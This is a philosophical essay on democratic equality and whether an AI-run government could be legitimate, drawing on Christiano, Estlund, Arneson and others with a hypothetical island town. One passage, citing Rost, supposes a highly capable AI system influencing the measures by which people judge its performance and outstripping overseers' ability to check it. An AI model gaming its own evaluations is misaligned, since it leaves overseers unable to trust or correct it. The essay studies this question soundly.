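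Brennan thinks this confuses competence with worth. He believes his plumber knows more about pipes and he knows more about economics, but he doesn't conclude that either of them is the better person. He accepts that it is often rude to announce such judgments. His brother-in-law, a surgeon, would be insufferable if he went round a shop telling customers that his medical judgment was better than theirs. But if one of them started choking, he should say he is a doctor and take charge. A bystander with no medical training who demanded a coin toss to decide who took charge, because they were equals, would be behaving badly. Brennan thinks politics resembles this emergency because bad government causes poverty and unjust wars, so if some people would govern better, others should put up with being told so.

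Christiano has a good reply to the choking case. Everyone in the shop agrees that the customer should be able to breathe, and everyone accepts a medical licence as evidence that someone can help. Christiano denies that politics has a comparable standard for moral expertise. Some people may understand better than others what a society should aim for, and individuals may be able to recognize them, but citizens have no publicly accepted way to identify them. Each citizen must therefore decide whom to listen to.

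Suppose the homeowners set a test and give votes only to those who pass. They ask about municipal bonds, whereas the renters would have asked about damp. Any choice of questions would be partisan, and Nadia would have good reason to think the test's writers had favoured their own interests, even if they hadn't meant to. Christiano can therefore object to an official ranking that rests on a disputed standard and gives the people who chose that standard power over everyone else, without claiming that judging someone less competent is wrong in itself.

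Christiano can also accept a large role for experts. In his division of labour, citizens choose a society's aims and how to trade one against another, while politicians, officials and scientists work out how to achieve them. He describes these citizens as being "in the driver's seat". The islanders would decide how much to pay for a more reliable ferry, and engineers would choose the engine. Nadia can defer to the engineers without losing standing, because they are serving aims that she had an equal part in choosing.

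The comparison with a surgeon also leaves out consent. A patient who knows far less than her surgeon may still refuse an operation, because being a worse judge is not normally enough to lose control of one's own body. However, Brennan can point out that a vote is also a small amount of power over other people. If Nadia votes for a reckless harbour scheme, her neighbours will have to pay for it too.

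Brennan also cites evidence that voters mostly support what they take to be the national interest, and infers that thousands of competent voters could be trusted not to rule selfishly. This doesn't answer Christiano, because his argument doesn't depend on rulers being selfish.

A better objection concerns Christiano's principle that justice must be seen to be done. Brennan points out that people can only see what is really there, so if an epistocracy produced more just results, citizens of a democracy who thought they were seeing justice done would be mistaken. Christiano can reply that they see their equal part in making decisions, which is real even when the decisions are bad. He would still have to show that this equal part is worth having even if it leads to worse laws.

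He answers that losing public recognition gravely harms a person's dignity. That answer has some force against Brennan's proposal to exclude the incompetent, but less against David Estlund's suggestion of extra votes for better judges, because nobody would lose the vote altogether.

### Can a machine withhold recognition?

Suppose an AI system now governs the island, and neither homeowners nor renters vote. Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that AI decisions can fail to respect people's dignity even when human experts would have made the same decisions.

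Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect, the respect people are due simply because they are human moral agents, from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. When a court sends a man to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save him, she thinks he is entitled to a decision-maker who appreciates what this will do to his life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system can't do it because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. Sending every defendant to an AI court would not help, because they would all receive the same treatment but no judge would have recognized any of them as a human being of equal worth.

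This argument fits courts better than legislatures. A judge faces the defendant, while legislators make general rules for people they will never meet. Susienka objects that an AI system judges people as members of statistical groups, but most human legislation also deals with people as members of groups, such as parents, drivers or tenants. If the system rather than the town council sets the ferry fares, Nadia loses very little individual attention. In the consulting version, she might get more than the council gave her.

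Susienka says that even if AI systems can one day bear moral weight, they would lack the obligations that arise from people's relationships with one another. This point is more useful to Christiano because it doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious. He says people need acknowledgement from their fellows, the others who share their world. An AI system might understand Nadia perfectly and value her highly without being one of her fellows.

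But if a machine's recognition can't meet the need, its failure to recognize Nadia is not much of an insult either. A neighbour who passes her without a word may be snubbing her, but an automatic door that doesn't open for her is just broken. Under the AI system, she may still miss the recognition that voters give one another, but the system has not judged her unworthy of it.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) responds to a common objection to algocracy, or rule by algorithms, that people can't see how it reaches its decisions. Volkov argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. If he is right, the standards people use to condemn human rulers apply less strongly to algorithmic ones,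 and opponents of algocracy need new arguments.

The people around an AI system do have duties, and they can insult others. Susienka stresses that people choose a system's training data, what counts as success, and where to use it. A bank might build a credit model that puts avoiding risky borrowers ahead of almost everything else, knowing that it will turn away some reliable ones. A rejected customer who blames the computer overlooks the bank's part in the decision. Likewise, somebody decided that an AI system should govern the island and what it should aim for. Whether Nadia has been insulted depends largely on who that was and whether they listened to her.

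Suppose the homeowners got tired of quarrelling, installed the system, and gave up their own votes at the same time. Nadia is no longer below them in the town's constitution. But they made the biggest decision in the town's history without her, and they may also have chosen the system's objective. If a company on the mainland installed the system and still updates it, all the islanders are below the company, as Nadia used to be below the homeowners.

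A century later, when everyone who installed the system has died and nobody can change it, it is harder to say who is insulting Nadia's great-granddaughter. No living person has judged her unfit to vote. She might say that her neighbours insult her by continuing to accept the arrangement, but they have no vote on it either, and people can resign themselves to a government without sharing its founders' opinions. She may have lost something valuable, though it is hard to name anyone who is denying it to her.

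The founders might have tried to preserve recognition by appointing a human governor to sign each law and explain it to the people it harmed. Susienka's argument suggests that this would not work, because someone who reports an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it is not taking responsibility for the decision. A governor who could refuse to sign would have a veto, which an AI-run government rules out, and might seldom use it anyway. Susienka quotes a warning by Karen Yeung, who studies the regulation of technology, that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for decisions they have little control over.

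### A better judge than any of us

The system's defenders would probably argue that it judges better than any human being. That claim need not demean anyone. Chess programs have been beating the best human players for decades, and this doesn't make the players worse as people or lower any of them relative to the others. The claim also implies nothing about whose interests matter. Nadia had reason to suspect the homeowners of favouring themselves when they ruled, but the system owns no house on the island, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

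The comparison with a child is harder to dismiss. Twenty pupils with one teacher are equal to each other, and she may serve all their interests well, but she still treats them all as children. They have no complaint because they are children. Adults in the same position might have one, and the fact that all the other adults were treated the same way would do little to answer it.

Under human rule, the two insults usually come together, because the people who treat others as incapable consider themselves capable. Under an AI government, they can occur separately, so Nadia could be the equal of every other human on the island and still have lost the standing of an adult who takes part in deciding how it is run. Her equality with other humans may satisfy Christiano's interest if that interest is only in being recognized as an equal, but it may not be enough if the interest includes being recognized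 as a competent adult. His name for the interest suggests the first reading, but much of the force of his remark about children and madmen depends on the second.

Whether the islanders' position is demeaning depends on what a vote is for. On one view, voting is a job done for the sake of good results, so the best candidate should have it. Islanders who insisted on setting the ferry timetable themselves, when the system's would get more patients to hospital in time, would then be like the bystander who wanted to toss a coin. On another view, voting is part of adult membership in a society, so modest competence is enough and the arrival of a better judge changes nothing, just as a patient keeps the right to refuse surgery when her hospital hires a better surgeon.

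Christiano is closer to the membership view, but much of his support for it comes from facts about human rulers, who are biased and cannot prove their moral expertise to those they rule. An unbiased AI ruler would weaken that support, but like the homeowners, it could not prove its moral expertise.

If the system's view of how much quiet to give up for jobs just reflects weights its makers chose, then calling it the better judge means calling the makers' values better than Nadia's, which ranks some people above others after all. Even if the system had worked out a better moral view of its own, islanders who disagreed with it would have to live under a ranking they had reason to doubt.

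Defenders of government by AI can still say that no citizen ranks below another if all of them are excluded. Sparks and Jayaram find that relational theories of equality have trouble explaining what is wrong with rule by automation, because these theories focus more on removing bad relations between people than on promoting valuable ones. An AI-run government would end the bad relation between voters and non-voters, but also the valuable one between people who govern themselves together. The defence is weakened by the people behind the system. A technician who can alter its objective, or a company that owns its computers, doesn't need a vote to rank above everybody else. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) adds that liberal states depend on officials who disagree with one another and resist orders. If a faction gained control of an automated government,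 there might be no such officials to resist it. Citizens could then be living under a hidden aristocracy while believing that nobody ranked above them.

### Affirming one another without votes

If recognition has to come from fellow citizens, perhaps they can give it in some way other than equal votes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the connection between equal votes and equal standing was an accident of history. Li explains in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage* that, for Dworkin, a society shows its members equal respect by distributing resources justly. On this view, there is a reason to keep equal votes because they have come to symbolize equal standing, but that reason would not apply in a society where people attached no such meaning to votes.

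Dworkin supports this by pointing out that voters accept electoral districts of different sizes without feeling demeaned, even though their votes then have slightly different weights. He would even let votes in poorer districts count for more. If he is right, people under an AI-run government could adopt a new symbol of their equal standing, such as a yearly oath of equality or an equal share of the island's income.

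Li poses a dilemma for Dworkin. If the symbol has no moral force, then people who fought for equal votes, such as the Chartists in nineteenth-century Britain, were acting on something like a prejudice. If it does have moral force, something other than people's attachment to it must explain why, because a group's attachment to a symbol doesn't by itself oblige everyone else to maintain it.

One might answer that some symbols need no deeper reason. Mourners wear black to show respect for the dead, and red would do as well if everyone agreed on it. Li replies that the colour of funeral clothes has no further consequences, while votes determine laws that the state enforces. Citizens can therefore demand a better justification for how their society distributes votes than "because people feel like it".

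Li is right that a distribution of power needs a justification, but it doesn't follow that the justification must be equal standing. Defenders of an AI-run government would justify it by its good policies instead. The argument is more effective against the oath. A homeowner gives up nothing by swearing that Nadia is his equal. Accepting that her vote counts as much as his is a more credible acknowledgement, because she may then help to outvote him and he will have to live with the result.

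Citizens under an AI-run government would have no political power to share, so they would have to show each other respect in other ways. Some of these also involve sacrifice. People can send their children to the same schools, help a neighbour whose opinions they dislike, or give up a privilege that the law allows them. Equal votes guarantee none of this, and many democracies are snobbish. Day to day, Nadia might get more acknowledgement from her neighbours in a friendly society ruled by AI than in a snobbish democracy. But she would lack the official acknowledgement that a democracy gives her by requiring that her vote be counted, even by people who despise her.

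### Collective moral achievement

The philosopher Sean Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, makes a different case against government by AI. Donahue defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI system that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group of people, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. Donahue objects instead that AI epistocracy, like every other form of epistocracy, gives a people too little opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement as a group, even though its members could still achieve a great deal as individuals.

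An example from Christiano helps show what such an achievement might be. For a long time, people who talked freely about sex at work didn't realize that this could intimidate and silence the women around them. Even the women affected may not have clearly understood what it was doing to them. It took decades to develop the concept of sexual harassment and to understand its effects. Christiano uses the example to show that people can oppress others while accepting the right principles, but it also describes a society learning something about justice and changing its conduct as a result.

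An AI-run government might have understood the problem and passed a good law in its first week. Women would have been better off, but the society's people could have taken credit only for obeying the law and perhaps for coming to agree with it, not for recognizing an injustice among themselves and ending it.

Susienka draws a related worry from the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey thought democracy depended on people having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, which they lose when they feel their contribution makes no difference. Susienka expects that if an AI system inferred people's preferences from their data and acted on them, people would come to feel detached from its decisions and less responsible for what their community did. She counts this as a loss of dignity for those who hand over the decisions. Donahue's objection doesn't depend on how anyone feels,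 since a people could lack achievements and still be content.

The obvious difficulty with leaving room for achievement is that people suffer in the meantime. A woman who put up with harassment for twenty years could fairly ask why she had to suffer so that her country could work out the answer for itself. A government that knew how to prevent a grave injustice and held back would be using its victims for other people's moral education. The case for leaving room for achievement seems stronger where delay does less harm, as in decisions about how to commemorate a war or how much to spend on parks, but there is also less to achieve in these decisions.

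Much moral achievement also happens outside government. Activists, lawyers and ordinary employees did much of the work of identifying sexual harassment before any legislature acted. People under an AI-run government could still do such work, organize boycotts or take in refugees. Donahue would have to explain why this is not enough. Plausibly, it is because a law commits the whole society, including people who would rather not contribute, while a voluntary campaign commits only those who join it.

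Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect, which people earn by their merits. Collective achievement earns a people appraisal respect, though the admiration it can bring may seem like a kind of recognition. Christiano's interest is in recognition, which Nadia is due whether or not she or her society has ever achieved anything.

The two also differ in what they require of institutions. Recognition belongs to each person and, for Christiano, requires an equal say. A people can achieve something together without one. Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, when most adults in Britain had no vote, though many of them had signed petitions or refused to buy slave-grown sugar. If that counts as a moral achievement of the British people, the good Donahue describes is separate from the interest in recognition. It is closer to authorship, except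 that it belongs to the people as a whole. It gives them a reason to keep humans making the laws, but doesn't settle whether Nadia should have the same vote as a homeowner.

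## Do the interests call for an equal say, or only for good treatment?

If the island gave each homeowner two votes and each renter one, Nadia would have a say in running the town, but not an equal one. Christiano thinks the three interests together require equal votes, but two of his critics disagree. Richard Arneson argues that a government can show its commitment to equality through its results, even if nobody votes. David Estlund argues that extra votes for people with better judgment need not imply that anyone's interests matter less.

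### Equality shown by results

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) applies to political power a principle declared by a character in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things belong to the people who are good for them. On this view, a person has a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to her produces the best results overall. Being born into a modern society therefore does not by itself give anyone a right to vote, just as noble birth does not give anyone a right to rule.

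Arneson thinks an autocracy could also meet Christiano's demand for publicity. In the passage Mladenović quotes, Arneson replies that "messages can be communicated in various ways", and that a government's policies are public, unlike what people do in their bedrooms.

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, imagines five strangers in danger high on a mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers who have guided people to safety before. The other two are novices, who demand an equal vote on the route because it affects everyone equally. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, who force the novices to accept their decisions. He thinks the case for their rule doesn't depend on the danger being brief, and would be just as good if the mountain were so tall that the descent took their whole lives.

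The longer descent seems to weaken his case. On a descent of a few hours, all five want to survive, and the climbers' records are good evidence that they know how. If the descent lasted a lifetime, the five would also have to decide who carries the tent and whether to slow down for someone who has grown old. A record of finding safe routes is little evidence of how well the climbers would make those decisions. They would also be more aware of their own burdens than of the novices'.

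Arneson thinks a democracy might have worse laws than a government of experts and still give people better lives, for instance because voting makes them more public-spirited. So he doesn't claim that experts have a right to rule. The AI-run government is stipulated to have policies at least as good as a democracy's, but Arneson could still oppose it on his own principle if people living under it became less willing to help one another.

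He also points out that democracies can create rigid hierarchies. He imagines a version of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland in which Catholics can vote, speak and organize freely, but a stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate them. A single leader who used power to keep everyone else on equal terms might produce a less hierarchical society, although the leader would stand above them all. Many of the majority's laws would violate Christiano's limits on majority rule. The example shows that equal votes do not guarantee equal relations, but it leaves open whether people could have fully equal relations without equal votes.

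### Extra votes for better judgment

In *Debate*, an exchange with Christiano, Estlund (2009) asks why someone's share in making decisions should match the weight her interests deserve. The two can differ. A child's interests matter as much as an adult's, for example, but few people conclude that she should vote.

Estlund thinks unequal votes convey unequal concern only if people believe unequal concern is the reason for them. John Stuart Mill recommended extra votes for people with better judgment, and Britain had a form of plural voting for some years. A country that adopted Mill's scheme could say that it wanted to advance everyone's interests equally and was giving more power to the people most likely to work out how.

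Christiano replies that people would disagree about who the better judges were. Estlund thinks this disagreement can support two different arguments. His own is that a society must be able to justify its basic arrangements to people with a wide range of reasonable views, and no official ranking of citizens' wisdom could meet that standard. Christiano needs a more specific claim, that people with fewer votes could reasonably suspect that the scheme is biased against their interests. Estlund agrees that they could if the supposed experts were all white men, but he is less sure that they could if the experts were college graduates. A voter might think graduates unbiased and still doubt that they would find the best laws, and nobody expects a democracy always to find them either.

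In a hypothetical town, 30 of the 100 voters are graduates. The town must spend its training budget on either university scholarships or apprenticeships. Twenty-four graduates and 24 non-graduates support scholarships.

| | For scholarships | For apprenticeships |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 24 + 24 = 48 | 6 + 46 = 52 |
| Two votes for each graduate | 48 + 24 = 72 | 12 + 46 = 58 |

The extra votes reverse the result whether the graduates understand better what the town will need in twenty years or just overrate their own education.

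Estlund asks whether people could reasonably suspect graduates of looking out only for their own interests. Christiano's argument doesn't require a suspicion that strong. If everyone tends to generalize from their own life, even well-meaning graduates will tend to make mistakes that favour people like themselves. Doubting that the scheme will succeed is different in principle from suspecting it of bias, but bias is one of the main reasons to expect it to fail.

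The graduates can make a similar complaint about equal votes, since 46 of the 52 people on the winning side are non-graduates, who have their own biases. Equal votes still let bias affect the result, but they don't give one group's biases extra weight from the start, and everyone in the town can see that.

### Christiano's reply and what it assumes

Christiano answered both critics in 2015. He argues that any standard of political competence is partisan, so people with less power or none would have very good reason to think that others had given their interests less weight. He thinks the same facts defeat Arneson's just autocracy.

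His reply treats exclusion as evidence of neglect. For a rough sense of how strong that evidence might be, suppose Nadia at first thinks the homeowners are equally likely to care about renters as much as themselves or to neglect them. She thinks neglectful homeowners would certainly keep renters from voting, while fair-minded ones would do so one time in five. Once she learns that renters can't vote, the odds of neglect are 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent.

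Arneson would tell her to look at the results. If fair-minded homeowners would be nine times as likely as neglectful ones to give renters such a good clinic, the odds of neglect fall to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36 percent. But suppose the homeowners have also traded some quiet in the harbour for more jobs. Nadia can't tell whether a fair town would have made the same trade. If fair-minded and neglectful homeowners seem equally likely to have made it, she has no reason to revise her suspicion.

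The numbers are invented, but they show where Arneson and Christiano disagree. Arneson assumes that people can recognize when a government acts justly. Christiano thinks they often can't, and that when they can't, they learn little more from a long record than from a short one.

The reply also has a gap, because a good reason to suspect neglect does not prove neglect, and the homeowners might in fact be fair. Christiano can say that Nadia is still worse off because she has to live with a suspicion she cannot settle. This answer appeals to her interests in judgment, so it depends on how much those interests can justify.

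### Is democracy the only way?

Christiano claims that democracy is the unique public realization of equality, which could be a claim about decision procedures or about how people's interests fare. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarizes him as holding that democracy is the only political arrangement that satisfies both publicity and equality, which fits both readings.

If the claim is that only democracy can publicly advance everyone's interests equally, a single working alternative refutes it. Mladenović suggests that people could keep inventing alternatives, including plural voting schemes and autocracies that rule justly, until the public realizations of equality formed a "wild disjunction", his term for a long list of arrangements with little else in common. An AI-run government with good policies and published accounts might belong on the list.

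Christiano makes only the claim about procedures. That claim rules out Arneson's autocracy, however just its laws are, because its subjects take no part in making them. It also rules out Estlund's plural voting.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it makes the argument depend more on the three interests. Arneson can accept that autocracy is an unequal way of making decisions and ask why that should matter to someone who is treated well under it. To answer him, Christiano needs her to have an interest in taking part. If he says only that she might suspect bad treatment, then all she wants is good treatment and some assurance of it.

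Estlund raises a further problem for the claim about procedures. Tossing a coin gives everyone the same influence over a decision, namely none. Anyone can see that this procedure is equal, but it is plainly not democracy. The same is true of an AI-run government, in which no one has a vote.

Christiano replies that wanting something distributed equally makes sense only if more of it is better, so a principle of equality must favour equal shares at the highest possible level. Estlund's counterexample is three friends choosing a film, who might be happy to let chance decide. Each can still insist that if they vote, every vote must count the same. They care about having equal influence without caring whether they have much of it.

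Public life is more important than a trip to the cinema, and most people would not let a coin toss decide their criminal code, though that may be because a coin would choose bad laws. To object to a procedure that chooses good laws but gives nobody any influence, Christiano has to show that influence is worth having in itself, and equality alone cannot show that.

### Equal influence or enough of it

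Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) argue in *Having enough of a say* that everyone should have enough political influence, and that this explains why the worst exclusions in history were wrong as well as equality does. A country that denies women the vote gives them less influence than it gives men, but also less than everyone is entitled to. Such cases therefore can't show that equality is what matters.

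This seems to allow plural voting, because someone with one vote might have enough even if her neighbour has two. Bengtson and Nielsen think it allows only a little, because political influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to a person depends on how much of it others have. A master's degree helps someone get a job if most applicants have a bachelor's degree, but not if they all have doctorates. Likewise, a person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but close to powerless if everyone else has two.

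They illustrate this with two selfish people deciding how to divide a cake. Whoever has more than half the voting power decides everything, so it makes no difference whether the other has 49 percent or 1 percent. They conclude that unequal influence necessarily leaves somebody with too little.

That holds for two people, but in larger groups unequal votes do not always produce unequal influence. Suppose three people have 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 3 of the 5. Nobody can win alone and any two can win together, so the person with one vote has exactly as much power as the others. She might still resent what having fewer votes suggests about her.

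Bengtson and Nielsen also consider a country of five million voters in which one randomly chosen person has two votes. They doubt that this leaves anyone else with too little influence. But they argue that if the extra vote is too small to do that, it is also too small to undermine people's equal protection of their interests or their relations as equals. They conclude that the demand for enough influence justifies one person, one vote wherever the demand for equal influence does.

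The two demands come apart in more extreme cases.

| Distribution of votes | Is influence equal? | Does everyone have enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has any | Yes | No |
| Everyone has one, except one person with two | No | Perhaps |
| Everyone has two, except one person with one | No | Probably not |
| One person has one, and nobody else has any | No | No |

An AI-run government falls in the second row. Bengtson and Nielsen mention a similar case, devised by Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl, in which a reliable deity writes an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws based on the current state of society. This arrangement satisfies a principle that requires only equal influence, but violates one that requires enough influence.

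They also hold that a surplus of something else can't make up for a lack of influence. A citizen with excellent health care but no say still has too little say, just as someone with a fine house but no food is still hungry. If they are right, good policies do not justify an AI-run government.

But their comparison assumes that a successful life needs political influence as it needs food, which Arneson denies. Christiano's interests might explain why a successful life needs influence. Influence protects people against a ruler's bias, but they need that protection less as the ruler becomes less biased. Being at home seems to require some way to shape one's surroundings, but a person could have that without a vote. The interest in recognition most strongly supports the need for influence, if it includes recognition as an adult competent to take part in government.

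Even then, it is unclear how much influence is enough. Bengtson and Nielsen reasonably say they don't need an exact threshold to condemn racist or sexist voting laws. They would need something closer to one to judge the version of the AI-run government that consults people. The woman from group B who persuades it to move a road has more effect on the law than most voters ever have, but the system could have ignored her. Whether she has enough influence depends on whether we count her effect on decisions or require control that nobody can withdraw, which consultation cannot provide.

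### Learning the truth about justice

Ten and others include an interest in learning the truth about justice among the interests in judgment, and this interest might give people another reason to want influence. Christiano thinks democracy should try to give citizens equal conditions for understanding politics. People learn by putting their views to others and hearing the objections. If Nadia has no vote, the homeowners have less reason to answer her, so she may keep a bad argument for years because nobody corrects it.

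Niko Kolodny objects that reflection doesn't require power. Nadia can read, argue with her friends and change her mind without any control over the town's decisions. Many people in prison or exile have thought deeply about justice, and some of the most powerful people have hardly thought about it. To reflect, Nadia needs education, free speech and people willing to talk to her.

Christiano can reply that power makes such people easier to find. This is plausible among human beings, who have limited time and spend more of it on those whose support they need. But the AI-run government could argue patiently with everybody. It could take Nadia's view of rent control more seriously than any candidate would, find the best argument for it, and show her where it fails. If her interest is in learning, this government might serve it better than a democracy where nobody listens to her for long.

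People also learn from the consequences of their own decisions. Residents who vote for a cheap sea wall and then see it collapse may remember the lesson better than people who only read about sea walls. But learning this way does not require equal votes, or much power for any one person. People can also do it in clubs, firms and school boards, which an AI-run government could leave alone.

If people learned most of what they believed about justice from the system that governed them, though, they would be poor judges of whether it governed justly. They might agree with it because they had learned the truth from it, or equally because they had absorbed its mistakes. Citizens can think about justice without having a vote, but their approval is evidence that their government is just only if they have some intellectual independence from it.

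### Does the partisan-standard reply hold against an AI?

Nadia could infer much less from her exclusion under an AI-run government. The homeowners exclude renters and keep their own votes, while the system excludes everyone, whatever its view of renters. In the earlier calculation, her exclusion is then equally likely whether or not the system neglects her, so the probability of neglect stays at 50 percent.

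The other part of Christiano's reply is harder to answer. He says that citizens have no agreed standard of political competence, and replacing a human candidate with an artificial one doesn't give them such a standard.

Some fields do have an agreed standard. Mathematicians can write a proof in a form that a computer program checks step by step. If an AI system produced such a proof, someone who distrusted its makers and didn't know how it found the proof could still confirm that it was correct.

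The same proof could also raise a question whose answer no program can check. Suppose the system had built on a mathematician's unpublished idea. Records might show how much of it the system had used, but people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much credit someone deserves for an idea that others complete. The system's success in mathematics would not be evidence that it would divide the credit fairly.

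Most political decisions mix the two kinds of question. A central bank's task is unusually clear, because anyone can compare the inflation rate with the target. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses central banks to show how a democracy's legislators can control officials who know more than they do. Legislators can tell whether the bank is meeting its target, question its leaders and replace them. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, they can still use the other checks.

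Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited field. Legislators would struggle to follow its reasons, so they would also struggle to judge its answers to their questions or know when to remove it. Checks that work independently for a central bank would weaken together for the AI system, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate its performance.

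Rost tests this imagined arrangement against six requirements, including legitimacy and accountability, and finds that it fails at least four for structural reasons. It fails them even though it is subject to human override and periodic reauthorization, which the AI-run government is not. Rost anticipates the objection that requirements drawn from democratic theory are bound to condemn a superhuman ruler, and answers that they give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability.

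Rost sees more promise in an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People could judge this from the authority's record without understanding how it thinks. But a very capable system could foresee how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements. It might also be the only one able to tell whether the measures captured what people cared about, in which case people would have to depend on its assessment of itself.

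That seems too pessimistic about some matters, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a proof that a computer can check. B's members don't need to understand traffic modelling to know whether lorries wake them at night. Rost's worry is more serious for the questions Christiano emphasizes, where people can't recognize a correct answer even when they have one in front of them.

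### What a convincing record would look like

A system could build a public record on matters people can check. It could predict journey times and noise at night before the bypass was built, and an independent body could measure both afterwards. If the country chose by lot which districts followed the system's plans, people could compare those districts with the rest. The comparison would help with Rost's concern that a powerful system changes conditions so much that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

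Christiano's theory adds basic rights and the economic minimum to the list. Democracy already has a good record here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a robust correlation between well-functioning democratic institutions and protection for rights such as fair trial and bodily integrity. An AI system would have to match that record. If it did, Christiano's reasoning might allow it a limited role, because he already accepts that reliable courts may strike down some laws. He would need a further reason to reject a more reliable AI court.

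None of this would show that the system was a better judge of what justice requires. A more ambitious test would let each group judge the system by its own standard. The homeowners could write an exam about municipal finance, and the renters one about housing. A human candidate who impressed one side would probably disappoint the other, which is why Christiano expects the choice of standard to be partisan. But if the system did better than the elected council by every group's standard, it would no longer matter whose standard the town used.

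The groups could judge its decisions in the same way. Suppose homeowners and renters each rate five years of the council's decisions from 0 to 10, then rate two plans that the system would have followed, according to its own output.

| | The council's decisions | The system's plan A | The system's plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners' rating | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Renters' rating | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Both groups prefer either plan to what the council did. That would be impressive evidence of good political judgment, and Christiano couldn't dismiss it by saying that the standard favoured one side.

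It would not settle which plan to follow. Homeowners prefer A and renters prefer B, so the town is again disputing how to divide the gains. Both groups rate Plan B a seven, but this does not make it the equal choice, because each group uses its own scale. The more the system could improve on the council, the more there would be to divide, and its record would not show that it divided things justly. Individuals might also disagree with the rest of their group, and some islanders would rate both plans lower because nobody had asked them to vote.

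A record of moral foresight would come closer to what is missing. The system could publish a list of accepted practices that it considered unjust, with its reasons, as someone in 1950 might have listed sexual harassment. If most people agreed with nearly all of the list forty years later, the system would have shown an unusual ability to see injustices before others did. Critics could reply that it had only predicted changes in opinion, and opinion can change for the worse. But people who had reached the new view by their own reasoning, and had good arguments for it, would find it hard to believe that their own opinions had changed for the worse.

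These records would be good evidence only if the people judging the system formed their views without its control. Their agreement would show much less if the system had governed them throughout those forty years, drafting the laws they grew up with and answering most of their questions. The best record would come from a long period in which the system gave advice and people were free to reject it. They would also need to reject it sometimes, or nobody would learn how the alternatives turned out.

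Rost suggests confining such a system to fields where people can assess the outcomes. The system could still do a great deal, such as forecasting floods and detecting unlawful discrimination. But it could not decide how much quiet the island should give up for jobs, and Christiano thinks people need equal votes on that sort of decision.

A record that convinced everyone would remove his objection that the standard of competence is partisan, but it wouldn't give the system a right to rule. Estlund, whom Rost cites on this point, denies that knowing better makes someone the boss. Arneson denies it too, because he thinks power should go wherever it does the most good. Nadia could accept that the system had better judgment than she did, as she might of a wise friend, and still ask why that means she shouldn't have a vote.

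## Would an equal vote to hand power to an AI satisfy the interests?

Nadia would have an answer if she and the other islanders had voted to put the system in charge. Stone and Mittelstadt's *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes who is entitled to hold power from how it should be used and for what ends. A good record shows only that the system would use power well, but a vote might entitle it to hold that power. If every vote counted the same, Nadia couldn't complain that the homeowners had decided without her.

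### Unequal votes that everyone chose

*Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* raises a similar challenge to Christiano by arguing that a two-stage plural voting system can satisfy both publicity and equality even though people end up with unequal votes. If so, Christiano is wrong that public equality requires equal votes.

Unlike Mill's scheme, a two-stage system, sometimes called procedural plural voting, doesn't need an official standard of good judgment. The islanders first vote as equals on how much each person's vote should count, then use those weighted votes to decide the issue. Nadia may end up with half a vote, but she can see how that weight was set, and she had an equal say in setting it.

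*Democratically Elected Aristocracies* (Heyd and Segal 2002) develops a scheme of this kind in detail. In the first round, each voter says how much weight each group of citizens should have on a particular issue, keeping the average weight per person at 1. Each group then receives the average of the weights voters gave it. In the second round, everyone votes on the issue itself.

Their numbers fit a dispute over the island's night ferry. Of 100 islanders, the 20 who live by the harbour want to stop the ferry and the other 80 want to keep it. The harbour residents and 20 of the others think only harbour residents should count, so they give each of them a weight of 5 and everyone else 0. The remaining 60 islanders would give each harbour resident 2.4 and everyone else 0.65. The averages are:

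- each harbour resident: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 3.44
- everyone else: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39

The side that wants to stop the ferry wins by 68.8 to 31.2, although it would have lost an ordinary vote by 80 to 20. Christiano might not object much to this result. His case for an equal say assumes that people have roughly equal stakes, and here the harbour residents have more at stake because the ferry wakes them up.

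Averaging also gives some protection against a selfish majority. Suppose 60 homeowners give all the weight to homeowners (1.67 each) and 40 renters give it all to renters (2.5 each). A homeowner's average weight is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, and a renter's is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so everyone ends up with an equal vote. If a simple majority set the weights, the homeowners could give the renters no weight at all. An equal vote in the first round therefore doesn't show that the second round treats people as equals.

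Heyd and Segal intend their scheme only for single issues, such as abortion law. They allow for an extreme case in which everyone consents to let one person decide such an issue. But they think general political power should be equal, because whoever has it can control many issues at once.

### From extra votes to an AI ruler

One can extend the two-stage structure to an AI system, though this goes well beyond what Heyd and Segal recommend. In the first stage, every adult has an equal vote on whether the system should make all law and policy from then on. If the proposal passes, the second stage begins, in which the system makes those decisions and nobody votes again.

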